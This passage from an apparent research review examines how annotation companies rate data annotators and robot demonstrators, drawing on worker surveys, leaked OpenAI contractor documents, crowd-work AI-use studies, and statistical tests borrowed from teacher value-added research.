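None of the studies reviewed here calculated influence-based ratings of people from one batch of work and then checked whether the ratings predicted the value of their next batch. Koh and colleagues came closest, but they compared predicted and actual effects for the same sentences. Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on demonstrations that the policy had not been trained on, but they scored those demonstrations directly rather than predicting their value from the operators' earlier work. Kane and Staiger's Los Angeles experiment did make this kind of prediction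 for teachers.

Experiments in which the retrained models improved therefore support using influence scores to remove bad data, but there is no comparable evidence for using them to decide whom to rehire. A manager who does so has to assume that a person's next batch will be as useful as the last one, even though the model, the tasks and the other people's data may all have changed.

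## Reports from annotation work: ratings, task assignment and shortcuts

Annotation companies publish little about how they rate people, so most of what outsiders know comes from worker surveys, interviews and leaked documents. The broadest source is AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) represents some contractors who work on Google's products, and it wrote the study with TechEquity, an advocacy group. They posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The results are good evidence that certain practices exist, but the percentages may overstate how common those practices are among data workers in general.

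### Ratings, suspensions and dismissals

*Engineered precarities* (2026), a report for GIZ, the German government's development agency, covers data workers in Africa and Asia and draws on more than 35 expert interviews. The table lists both studies' main claims about ratings.

| Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The standards for staying in good standing were completely clear to 14% of workers, somewhat unclear to 50% and very unclear to 36% | Survey (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) |
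| 31% of workers had experienced a suspension, and 88% of those got no pay during it | Survey (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) |
| Telus, an annotation company, rates workers every week on quality-control tasks | One worker's account (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) |
| GlobalLogic, another annotation company, expected 97% accuracy | One worker's account (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) |
| Measures of speed or accuracy can trigger a warning or removal | Expert interviews and earlier research (GIZ) |

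A weekly score can be very noisy. Suppose a company sets a 97 percent target and checks 20 tasks a week. A single mistake gives a score of 95 percent, so a worker whose true accuracy is 97 percent would miss the target in 46 percent of weeks. Even a worker with 99 percent accuracy would miss it in 18 percent.

Reviewers can also be wrong. A business expert who used to work for the platform Outlier said in an interview that they had lost marks because of a reviewer who had no expertise in business. Managers preferred not to handle appeals and advised doing more good work to raise the average. That would reduce the effect of an occasional reviewing error, but it would not help someone whose reviewers regularly mark correct expert answers as wrong.

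People also lose work for reasons unrelated to their ratings. Deccan Herald, summarizing an investigation by *Wired*, reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed without warning more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people lost their jobs at random, whether they did well or badly. A list of dismissed annotators is therefore an unreliable record of who did poor work.

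### Unfamiliar tasks and sorting

In the survey, 87 percent of workers said they were given tasks they were not adequately trained for, while 13 percent said this never happened. About 46 percent said it happened several times a week or more.

Poor training lowers accuracy, but it makes comparisons between annotators unfair only if some get more unfamiliar tasks. In an invented example, two annotators are both right on 98 percent of familiar tasks and 80 percent of unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar tasks make up 10 percent of the first annotator's work and 40 percent of the second's, the first will be 96.2 percent accurate overall and the second 90.8 percent.

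The interviews suggest several ways that assignments could differ between people, though the survey did not measure how much they do. One GlobalLogic worker had become skilled at checking a language model's answers for accuracy and tone, and then the company switched her without warning to different tasks every day. Google used to encourage raters to pass specialized items to someone with the right expertise. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it changed this policy in late 2024 and encouraged them to rate whatever parts they understood. More than 60 percent of workers said they at least occasionally skipped or passed on tasks because the time limit was too short. If a company scores only finished tasks, it will rate these people on an easier selection of work.

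Some annotators choose their own tasks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked internal material to describe how hundreds of OpenAI contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. They read a user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, and rate and critique several answers. They select tasks from a dashboard but see each prompt only afterward, which limits their ability to pick easy ones.

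### OpenAI contractors removed for using AI

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models because they used AI to do it. The article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on internal documents, interviews with contractors and a statement from Mercor, a company that hires them.

According to the leaked documents, a project can include more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom review the others' work. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI detection tools, which one document calls unreliable, or any other AI, including Grammarly. They must judge whether a worker used AI from the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell workers why they suspect AI, because people who know what reviewers look for can hide their AI use more easily.

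In interviews, two contractors said people had lost work for using AI, and one called it the surest way to be removed quickly. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor said in a statement that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

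A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Reviewers looking for signs of AI would not catch this, but test questions with clear answers might.

### How often crowd workers use AI

Researchers have measured AI use mainly on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, websites where people do small paid tasks. The first studies date from 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts, a tedious task that a chatbot can do easily. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gave the same survey about drones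 and privacy to people on both sites. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared 408 Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories with records of the studies they had completed.

| Work | Site and year of data | Estimated AI use | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | 33–46% of workers | Keystrokes and a text classifier |
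| Summaries | Prolific, 2023 | About 30% of summaries | Text classifier |
| Privacy survey | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | 84% of participants | Copying and pasting, and self-reports |
| Privacy survey | Prolific, 2025 | 8% of participants | Copying and pasting, and self-reports |
| All kinds of studies | Prolific, 2022–2026 | 1% of submissions | ChatGPT histories |

The 1 percent figure comes from 712,930 submissions and is the only estimate in the table based on direct observation of ChatGPT use. It could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. Most had used it on at least one study, but 5 percent of the workers produced 64 percent of the assisted submissions. None of these figures applies directly to AI companies' contractors,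 who work under different pay, rules and supervision.

Ordinary quality ratings do not seem to identify AI users. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved and paid for 99.6 percent of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7 percent of the others. Of the assisted submissions with a payment decision, 60 were made under instructions that clearly banned AI, and researchers approved all 60. Every participant in Xu and Malkin's study had a past approval rate above 98 percent, including those from Mechanical Turk, most of whom appeared to use AI.

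Using AI can even improve a worker's score. The Prolific summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40 percent of the important keywords, compared with 31 percent for the rest. The AI-attributed summaries were also more alike, which is a problem for a company paying for varied human judgment.

Preventive measures help only partly. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked people directly not to use AI and showed them the text as an image, estimated use fell from 28 to 16 percent. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting, and 29 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a labeling project that banned AI, blocked known AI browsing agents and flagged anyone who copied text. It also excluded people who failed two of the three attention checks in a batch of 30 posts. These checks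 told annotators which label to select, and Xu and Malkin warn that language models can easily answer such checks.

### False accusations and secret evidence

Reviewers who rely on suspicion will accuse some honest people, especially where AI use is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of submissions made with AI, $s$ the share of those that reviewers catch, and $f$ the share of honest submissions that they wrongly suspect. The chance that a suspected submission really involved AI is

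$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of AI-assisted submissions and wrongly suspect 2 percent of honest ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 submissions.

| Made with AI | Rightly suspected | Wrongly suspected | Share of suspicions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 71% |
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 18% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 140 | 6% |

OpenAI's reviewers must look at a person's overall pattern, which should reduce these errors because heavy AI users will raise suspicion repeatedly. But so will an honest annotator who naturally writes polished, formal prose, and more samples of that person's writing would only make the reviewers more confident in their mistake.

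The usual clues to AI use are also weak. OpenAI's reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. In Xu and Malkin's study, the people suspected of using AI took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people rated how likely each answer was to be AI-written. They suspected 6 participants whose copying, pasting and self-reports gave no sign of AI use, and cleared 11 who showed such signs. The study had no certain record of who used AI, so nobody knows which judgments were right.

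Researchers punish workers on similar evidence. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, and 44 had noticed AI-written answers in their own data. These 44 most often cited writing style and unusual speed as clues (64 percent each). About 39 percent had rejected submissions, and the same share had blocked workers.

Keeping the clues secret makes cheating harder to hide, but it also makes false accusations harder to contest. An annotator who knew which answer looked suspicious could produce notes or an earlier draft. Without that information, the annotator is much like the Houston teachers who could not check a secret formula. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker, said in an interview that the platform withholds the reasons for suspensions to stop scammers, and that honest workers deserve to know why they are losing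 their income. A company could keep its clues confidential and still let an independent reviewer see the evidence, or give the accused annotator a supervised task.

### Paying annotators when a model fails

Some annotators have to find prompts that a model handles badly, and their success rate depends on the model as well as the annotator. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a project that gave workers two hours to make a model "break" and paid only those who succeeded. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting paid. If the developer improves the model and the chance per attempt falls to 1 percent, the same person has only an 18 percent chance.

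Paying workers when a model fails also rewards trick questions. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers either to write ordinary questions about short Wikipedia passages or to try to fool a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool the model got another 15 cents for each success, so they could double their pay. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions of each kind. The table shows how often one model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer.

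| Training questions | Tested on questions that had fooled a model | Tested on ordinary questions | Tested on an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled the model | 49.2% | 67.9% | 41.4% |
| Random sample from workers trying to fool it | 48.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9% | 74.4% | 51.0% |

The questions that earned bonuses were the best training data for similar questions and the worst for the other two tests. Data from workers trying to fool a model usually gave worse results on 12 other datasets. A company that rated these workers by the number of failures they found would have given the most credit for data that was less useful elsewhere. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the bonus, because workers trying to fool the model also saw its answers. The models were tiny by current standards.

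A question can seem to fool a model because the worker who wrote it marked the wrong answer. Kaushik and colleagues counted the model as fooled whenever its answer differed enough from the worker's. To limit mistakes, they had other people check about a fifth of the questions, and discarded all of a worker's questions if at least 20 percent of those checked were faulty.

Wrong answers can get past experts too. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of very difficult academic questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The share of wrong answers is lower than the number of corrections suggests, because the team also fixed problems such as formatting. On questions whose wording or reference answer had been wrong, the models' average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage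 points after the corrections, so many apparent model failures had been the question writers' mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions from the same test. These audits show that faulty questions can be mistaken for hard ones, but they don't establish that payment caused the errors.

Better rules can reduce the pressure to write such questions. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), annotators could submit their work after fooling the model once, or after at least 10 attempts even if they never fooled it. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepted a question only if at most three of five models solved it, but it also required contributors to write out a full solution, which exposed several mistakes. The authors then rechecked every question that no model had solved.

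### What companies do not disclose

None of these surveys, interviews, leaked documents or company statements describes a developer that rates individual annotators by how much their data improve a model. This is only weak evidence that no developer does so, because many data workers sign confidentiality agreements, and a developer could calculate such ratings without telling the workers or the company that hired them.

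Companies also haven't published how many tasks they check before removing someone, how they adjust for difficult assignments, or how often appeals succeed. No public count exists of how many people have lost work over suspected AI use, or how many of them were innocent. Mercor says it removes people after confirming that they used AI, but it doesn't explain in its statement what counts as confirmation.

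## Applying the tests to annotation and demonstration records

Annotation companies have published little evidence that their ratings of annotators are accurate, but they have the records to check. The tests that economists developed for teacher ratings need only small changes to work on these records.

### Two annotators with different assignments

In an invented example, annotator A is better than annotator B at both easy and hard items, but most of A's items are hard and most of B's are easy.

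| | Easy items | Hard items | Share of items that are hard | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 80% | 79.0% | 85.0% |
| B | 93% | 70% | 20% | 88.4% | 81.5% |

A rating based on overall accuracy puts B 9.4 points ahead. If both had worked on an equal mix of easy and hard items, A would have been 3.5 points ahead.

A company could create this pattern by trying to make good use of its strongest annotators and giving them the hardest questions, which lowers their raw scores. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) reviews methods that match questions to workers by difficulty and past performance, though few such methods were in wide use on commercial platforms at the time.

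If the company knows which items are hard, it can adjust for difficulty, but the ratings will depend on how it does so. One option, based on the simplest value-added model, is to compare each person's accuracy with the accuracy expected from everyone's results on the same kinds of items. With 1,000 items each, A and B have a combined accuracy of 93.4 percent on easy items and 74.0 percent on hard ones. A's expected accuracy is then 77.9 percent, which gives A a rating of +1.1, and B's rating is −1.1.

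The annotators are now in the right order, but the gap between them is 2.2 points instead of 3.5. A labeled most of the hard items used to calculate the expected accuracy, so A's skill made hard items look easier than they are. Estimating annotator and difficulty effects in one regression gives the correct gap of 3.5 points.

In real records, it is often unclear whether a difference comes from the people or their assignments. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports success rates of 60 to 89 percent for four people on their first attempts at unaltered web browser tasks. But the four may not have worked on the same websites or difficulty levels, and with about 35 attempts each, chance alone gives each rate a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

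*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes a similar problem with people who scored computer-generated images. Some gave unusually high or low scores on average, which could mean they were biased or had received unusually good or bad images. After a correction for the images each person received, only a few still looked biased.

### When the difficulty marks are wrong

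Suppose the company marks each item as easy or hard, but some marks are wrong at random. The table compares A and B after the company adjusts for these marks.

| Share of marks that are wrong | A's adjusted accuracy | B's adjusted accuracy | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 81.5% | +3.5 |
| 5% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 0.0 |
| 10% | 82.2% | 84.7% | −2.5 |
| 20% | 80.6% | 86.6% | −6.0 |
| 50% (the marks contain no information) | 79.0% | 88.4% | −9.4 |

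If only 5 percent of items are marked with the wrong difficulty, A's lead disappears. At 20 percent, half of A's items marked "easy" are actually hard, compared with 6 percent of B's. B then looks better on both kinds of item, so a manager who compares the annotators separately on each kind will still reach the wrong conclusion.

Real measures of difficulty could easily be this poor. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) scored the difficulty of sentences from medical texts by how closely crowd workers' labels matched a model's predictions. These scores correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 with agreement among the workers, although both are plausible signs of difficulty. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of research on crowd work, mentions asking workers how difficult a task was. But workers who know that their rating depends on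 the answer have a reason to call every task hard.

### A falsification test for annotators

To check whether its difficulty marks are good enough, a company can look for an annotator's "effect" on something that was already fixed before the annotator saw the item. One candidate is whether an earlier AI model got the item wrong:

$$m_i = \alpha + \beta d_i + \delta_{j(i)} + u_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the earlier model was wrong about item $i$ and 0 if it was right, $d_i$ is the item's difficulty mark, and $\delta_{j(i)}$ is the apparent effect of the annotator who later labeled the item. If the marks capture every relevant difference between the items that different annotators get, these effects will differ only by chance.

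Suppose the earlier model was wrong on 10 percent of easy items and 40 percent of hard ones. Its error rate is then 34 percent on A's items and 16 percent on B's. If all the marks are correct, the adjustment removes this 18-point gap. If 20 percent of the marks are wrong, the error rates on A's and B's items with the same mark still differ by 13 points. With 1,000 items each, the standard error is about 2 points, so the company would easily detect the problem.

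The company can measure what chance would produce by shuffling the annotators' names among items with the same mark and repeating the calculation, much as Bitler and colleagues reassigned students at random in their study of height. If annotators receive work in batches, the company should shuffle whole batches.

The earlier model has to be independent of the annotators. If A's own labels served as the correct answers, A's mistakes would count as errors by the model. If the model had learned from A's past labels, it might do unusually well on the kinds of items A tends to get.

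For robot demonstrators, the company could use the object's starting position, the robot's calibration error that morning, or the success rate of an older policy from that position. If any of these depends on who recorded the demonstration, the demonstrators are working under different conditions.

As with Rothstein's tests of teachers, a failure is evidence of sorting that the difficulty marks don't capture, but it doesn't prove that the ratings are biased. The earlier model might have failed on blurry photographs that people can read easily, so an annotator who gets many of them is at no disadvantage. A company can also pass the test and still have biased ratings, for example if one annotator gets most of the long documents, which tire people but don't make the model less accurate.

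As a follow-up check, Goldhaber and Chaplin mention adding students' older scores to the value-added model to see whether teachers' ratings change. A company can do the same by comparing annotators only on items with the same mark and the same result from the earlier model. If people and the model make mistakes independently on equally difficult items, this comparison reduces B's false lead only from 6.0 to 5.4 points. A change in the ratings confirms that the sorting matters, but a small change does not mean the bias is small, because the earlier model's result is a poor measure of difficulty.

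### A prediction test with randomly assigned items

A company can measure the bias more directly by assigning some new work at random, as researchers did with classes in the teacher experiments:

1. Rate annotators on their ordinary work, with whatever adjustments and shrinkage the company normally uses.
2. Set aside a share of new items, such as 5 percent, and choose at random who gets each one from the people qualified to do it. Do not tell annotators which items these are.
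3. Have experts grade the answers without knowing who gave them.
4. Regress the results on the past ratings.

As with teachers, the slope should be close to 1. The unadjusted ratings for A and B fail this test. They predict that A will score 9.4 points lower than B, but A scores 3.5 points higher on a random mix in which half the items are hard. The slope is 3.5 divided by −9.4, or about −0.37.

A real test needs more people. Suppose 100 annotators have an average accuracy of 85 percent, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and their past ratings have a reliability of 0.8. If each annotator gets 100 random items, the standard error of the slope is about 0.11, so the 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about 0.22. That is slightly more precise than the math result in the Measures of Effective Teaching experiment, which involved more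 than a thousand teachers.

Skipped items could spoil the test in the same way as students changing teachers after the lottery. If low-rated annotators skip the hardest of their randomly assigned items, their remaining results will look too good. The company therefore needs to record skips and check whether they are related to the ratings.

The closest existing study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for months. In one job, workers wrote questions and answers about randomly selected images, and other workers voted on whether the answers were right. The researchers used each person's early accuracy to predict accuracy on the last 10 percent of their tasks.

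| Prediction based on | Average error |
|---|---|
| The average of all workers | 6.9 points |
| The person's average on the first 5 tasks | 3.4 points |
| The person's average on the first 200 tasks | 3.0 points |
| A learning curve fitted to the first 200 tasks | 1.4 points |

Data from five tasks, about 70 question-answer pairs, cut the error in half. Forty times as much data barely improved the simple average, probably because people were still learning at the start. The fitted curve accounted for that learning and did much better.

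These results support using early work to predict later work on the same job, but they do not rule out lasting bias. Workers saw random images but chose their own questions. Hata and colleagues note that questions beginning with "why" or "when" were often ambiguous and that voters often marked them wrong. A worker who always asked about colors could therefore score high throughout without being more skilled. The predictions also covered only workers with at least 200 completed tasks, and the study did not report a slope.

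### How many items a rating needs

A rating can pass both tests and still be too noisy for decisions about individuals. AHRQ's *Reliability formula*, which the US health research agency uses for hospitals' readmission rates, also works for annotators' accuracy:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/n}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across annotators, $p$ is their average accuracy, and $n$ is the number of items checked per annotator. If $\sigma$ is 4 percentage points and $p$ is 85 percent, then $\sigma^2$ is 0.0016 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.1275.

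| Items checked per person | Reliability | Shrunken rating for someone who got 94% right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 86.8% |
| 50 | 0.39 | 88.5% |
| 100 | 0.56 | 90.0% |
| 319 | 0.80 | 92.2% |
| 718 | 0.90 | 93.1% |

With 50 items, most of the variation in ratings comes from luck. Liu and colleagues recommend a few dozen to a hundred test questions. That may be enough to encourage careful work or catch someone who answers at random, but by this calculation it is too few to rank competent annotators.

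Easy questions are even less informative. The AHRQ formula measures differences between hospitals on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds, and then converts them to percentages. If annotators differ in skill by the same amount on that scale, but easier questions raise average accuracy to 95 percent, the standard deviation of their accuracy shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points. The company then needs about 856 items per person for a reliability of 0.8.

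The time required depends on the work. Hata and colleagues found that experienced workers took about 3.4 seconds to check whether an answer matched an image, so 319 of these items would take about 18 minutes. If each item takes an expert an hour, 319 items would take about eight weeks of full-time work, and someone would also have to establish the correct answers.

The formula assumes that an annotator's mistakes are independent. Someone who misreads an instruction will get many similar items wrong together. If items come in batches of $b$ and results within a batch have a correlation of $\rho$, the company has to multiply the number of items by

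$$1 + (b-1)\rho$$

With batches of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 606 items instead of 319, and 50 items give a reliability of 0.25. Spreading the checks over more batches is therefore better than checking more items in each.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show how much batches can matter in the related problem of comparing two AI models using human labels. They used a dataset in which the same people labeled each batch of 20 social media comments for toxicity, and simulated a model with 30 percent of its responses randomly altered. When they ignored the batches, 500 labels appeared to be enough to detect the difference in accuracy, but accounting for the batches raised the number needed to 2,500.

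Different people's answers may also be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that shared working conditions and exposure to the same content could shift several raters' preferences together, but calls it an open question whether this happens in preference annotation. If it does, a team that had a bad week will look less skilled than another team, and checking more of that week's work will not correct the error.

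### When the outcome is a robot's success

Ratings based on a trained policy have more sources of noise than ratings based on labels, because chance affects both the training and the robot's trials. Even with 100 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for a policy that succeeds about half the time extends about 10 percentage points on either side, according to *RoboLab* (2026).

More trials don't reduce the noise from training. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes four versions of the SmolVLA policy trained on the same 200 recordings with different random seeds. In ten trials each, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10. The four versions were almost equally accurate at predicting the actions in recordings they had not trained on, so this measure would not have revealed the difference. For another type of policy in the study, the differences between seeds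 were small enough to be chance.

If a developer trains $R$ policies on one person's demonstrations and runs each of them $m$ times, the reliability of the average success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_s^2/R + p(1-p)/(Rm)}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation between demonstrators and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation between training runs. The table assumes that both are 10 percentage points and that policies succeed half the time on average.

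| Training runs per person | Trials per policy | Total trials | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.74 |

With one training run, the reliability cannot exceed 0.5, however many trials the robot completes. Dividing 100 trials among ten training runs instead of using one raises the reliability from 0.44 to 0.74.

Even this reliability applies only to one set of recordings. To rate the person, the developer has to check whether the results recur in sets recorded on different days. The developer also has to train a separate policy on each person's data, because a shared policy's performance depends on everyone's demonstrations.

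### What is easier and harder to test than in schools

A company can give the same item to any number of annotators, whereas a student can take fourth grade with only one teacher at a time. In one dataset that Pandita and colleagues used, all 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, so sorting cannot affect comparisons between them. Complete overlap is expensive, though, and this dataset required about 43,000 labels.

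Annotators' error rates can be estimated from agreement even when their tasks only partly overlap. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, extended their method to workers who have each done only some of the tasks. In their example, three workers each label 80 of 100 tasks, and every pair has at least 60 tasks in common. But the method assumes that tasks are equally difficult, so a company still has to avoid giving one person most of the hard ones.

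A few shared items are not enough to rate people. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had six annotators each judge 10 regular items and 2 shared ones. It balanced the regular assignments so that everyone saw the same kinds of prompts and models, which reduces sorting. But a company that scored people on two shared items could only give them 0, 50 or 100 percent.

Random assignment is also easy to arrange. Economists needed principals and parents to cooperate in randomizing classes, while a company can change the software that distributes the work. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence* randomly allocated 100 patients' scans to each of 11 radiologists to compare them with a model. Any differences in the difficulty of their cases would therefore be due to chance, which statistical tests can account for.

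However, annotation has no control as useful as a student's earlier test score, which did the most to reduce bias in teacher ratings, because a new item has no history. An earlier model's error can partly substitute for that history, but the example with A and B shows that one weak measure may help little.

Annotators' tasks also change more than teachers' subjects do. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains about 6 million labels that 2,413 workers at the Chinese company NetEase gave over roughly six months, on tasks that included comparing gestures, faces and facial expressions. Some workers' accuracy on one set of tasks differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Some of these gaps may come from sets in which the worker answered only a few questions, but a rating from one kind of task may not predict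 accuracy on another very well.

A robot operator's own work can change the task. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience corrected a robot as it hung up mugs, and the robot's policy learned from the corrections between rounds. One operator's cumulative share of time spent intervening fell from 34.6 to 19.9 percent, while another's fell only from 16.4 to 14.7 percent. An operator whose early corrections improve the policy has fewer mistakes to correct later, so choosing the mugs at random would not make the operators' later rounds comparable.

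Many annotators leave before a company can rate them reliably. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to an accuracy requirement of 70 or 96 percent, based on simple questions with known answers. They told only some of the workers their score and the requirement. Fewer than 10 percent of workers reached the 50th task. Average accuracy was between 93 and 95 percent in every group, so workers did not relax when the requirement was low. But where the requirement was high and visible, 200 of 267 workers stopped once they fell below it. A prediction test that includes only people who stay would miss most of those who left because of their rating.

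Disputed questions are the hardest problem because random assignment does not solve them. In Liu and colleagues' model of preference work, annotators judge some questions carefully and answer the rest by coin flip. Suppose they judge 85 percent of questions carefully on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people, and the company scores them by agreement with a careful expert. If 95 percent of the public prefers the same answer to each question, the company needs about 320 questions per person to reach a reliability of 0.8. If only 60 percent of the public agrees, even careful answers match the expert's barely more often than chance, and the company needs about 250,000 questions per person.
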